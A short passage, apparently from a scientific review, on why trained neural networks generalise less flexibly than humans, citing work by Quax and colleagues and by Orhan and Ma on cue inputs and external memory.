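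Some of this inflexibility comes from what the networks receive as input. Quax and colleagues' classification network could switch between two priors because it had trained on both and received a cue indicating which one applied. A search network could receive the target's orientation as an input and train on many targets. It would still have to learn how to use the new input, and it would not gain a person's ability to follow an unfamiliar instruction. Orhan and Ma suggest neural networks that control an external memory as a promising way to learn faster and generalise better. They expect that ordinary networks trained to reduce their errors will not fully account for the performance of humans, and possibly of other animals, even in simple tasks.
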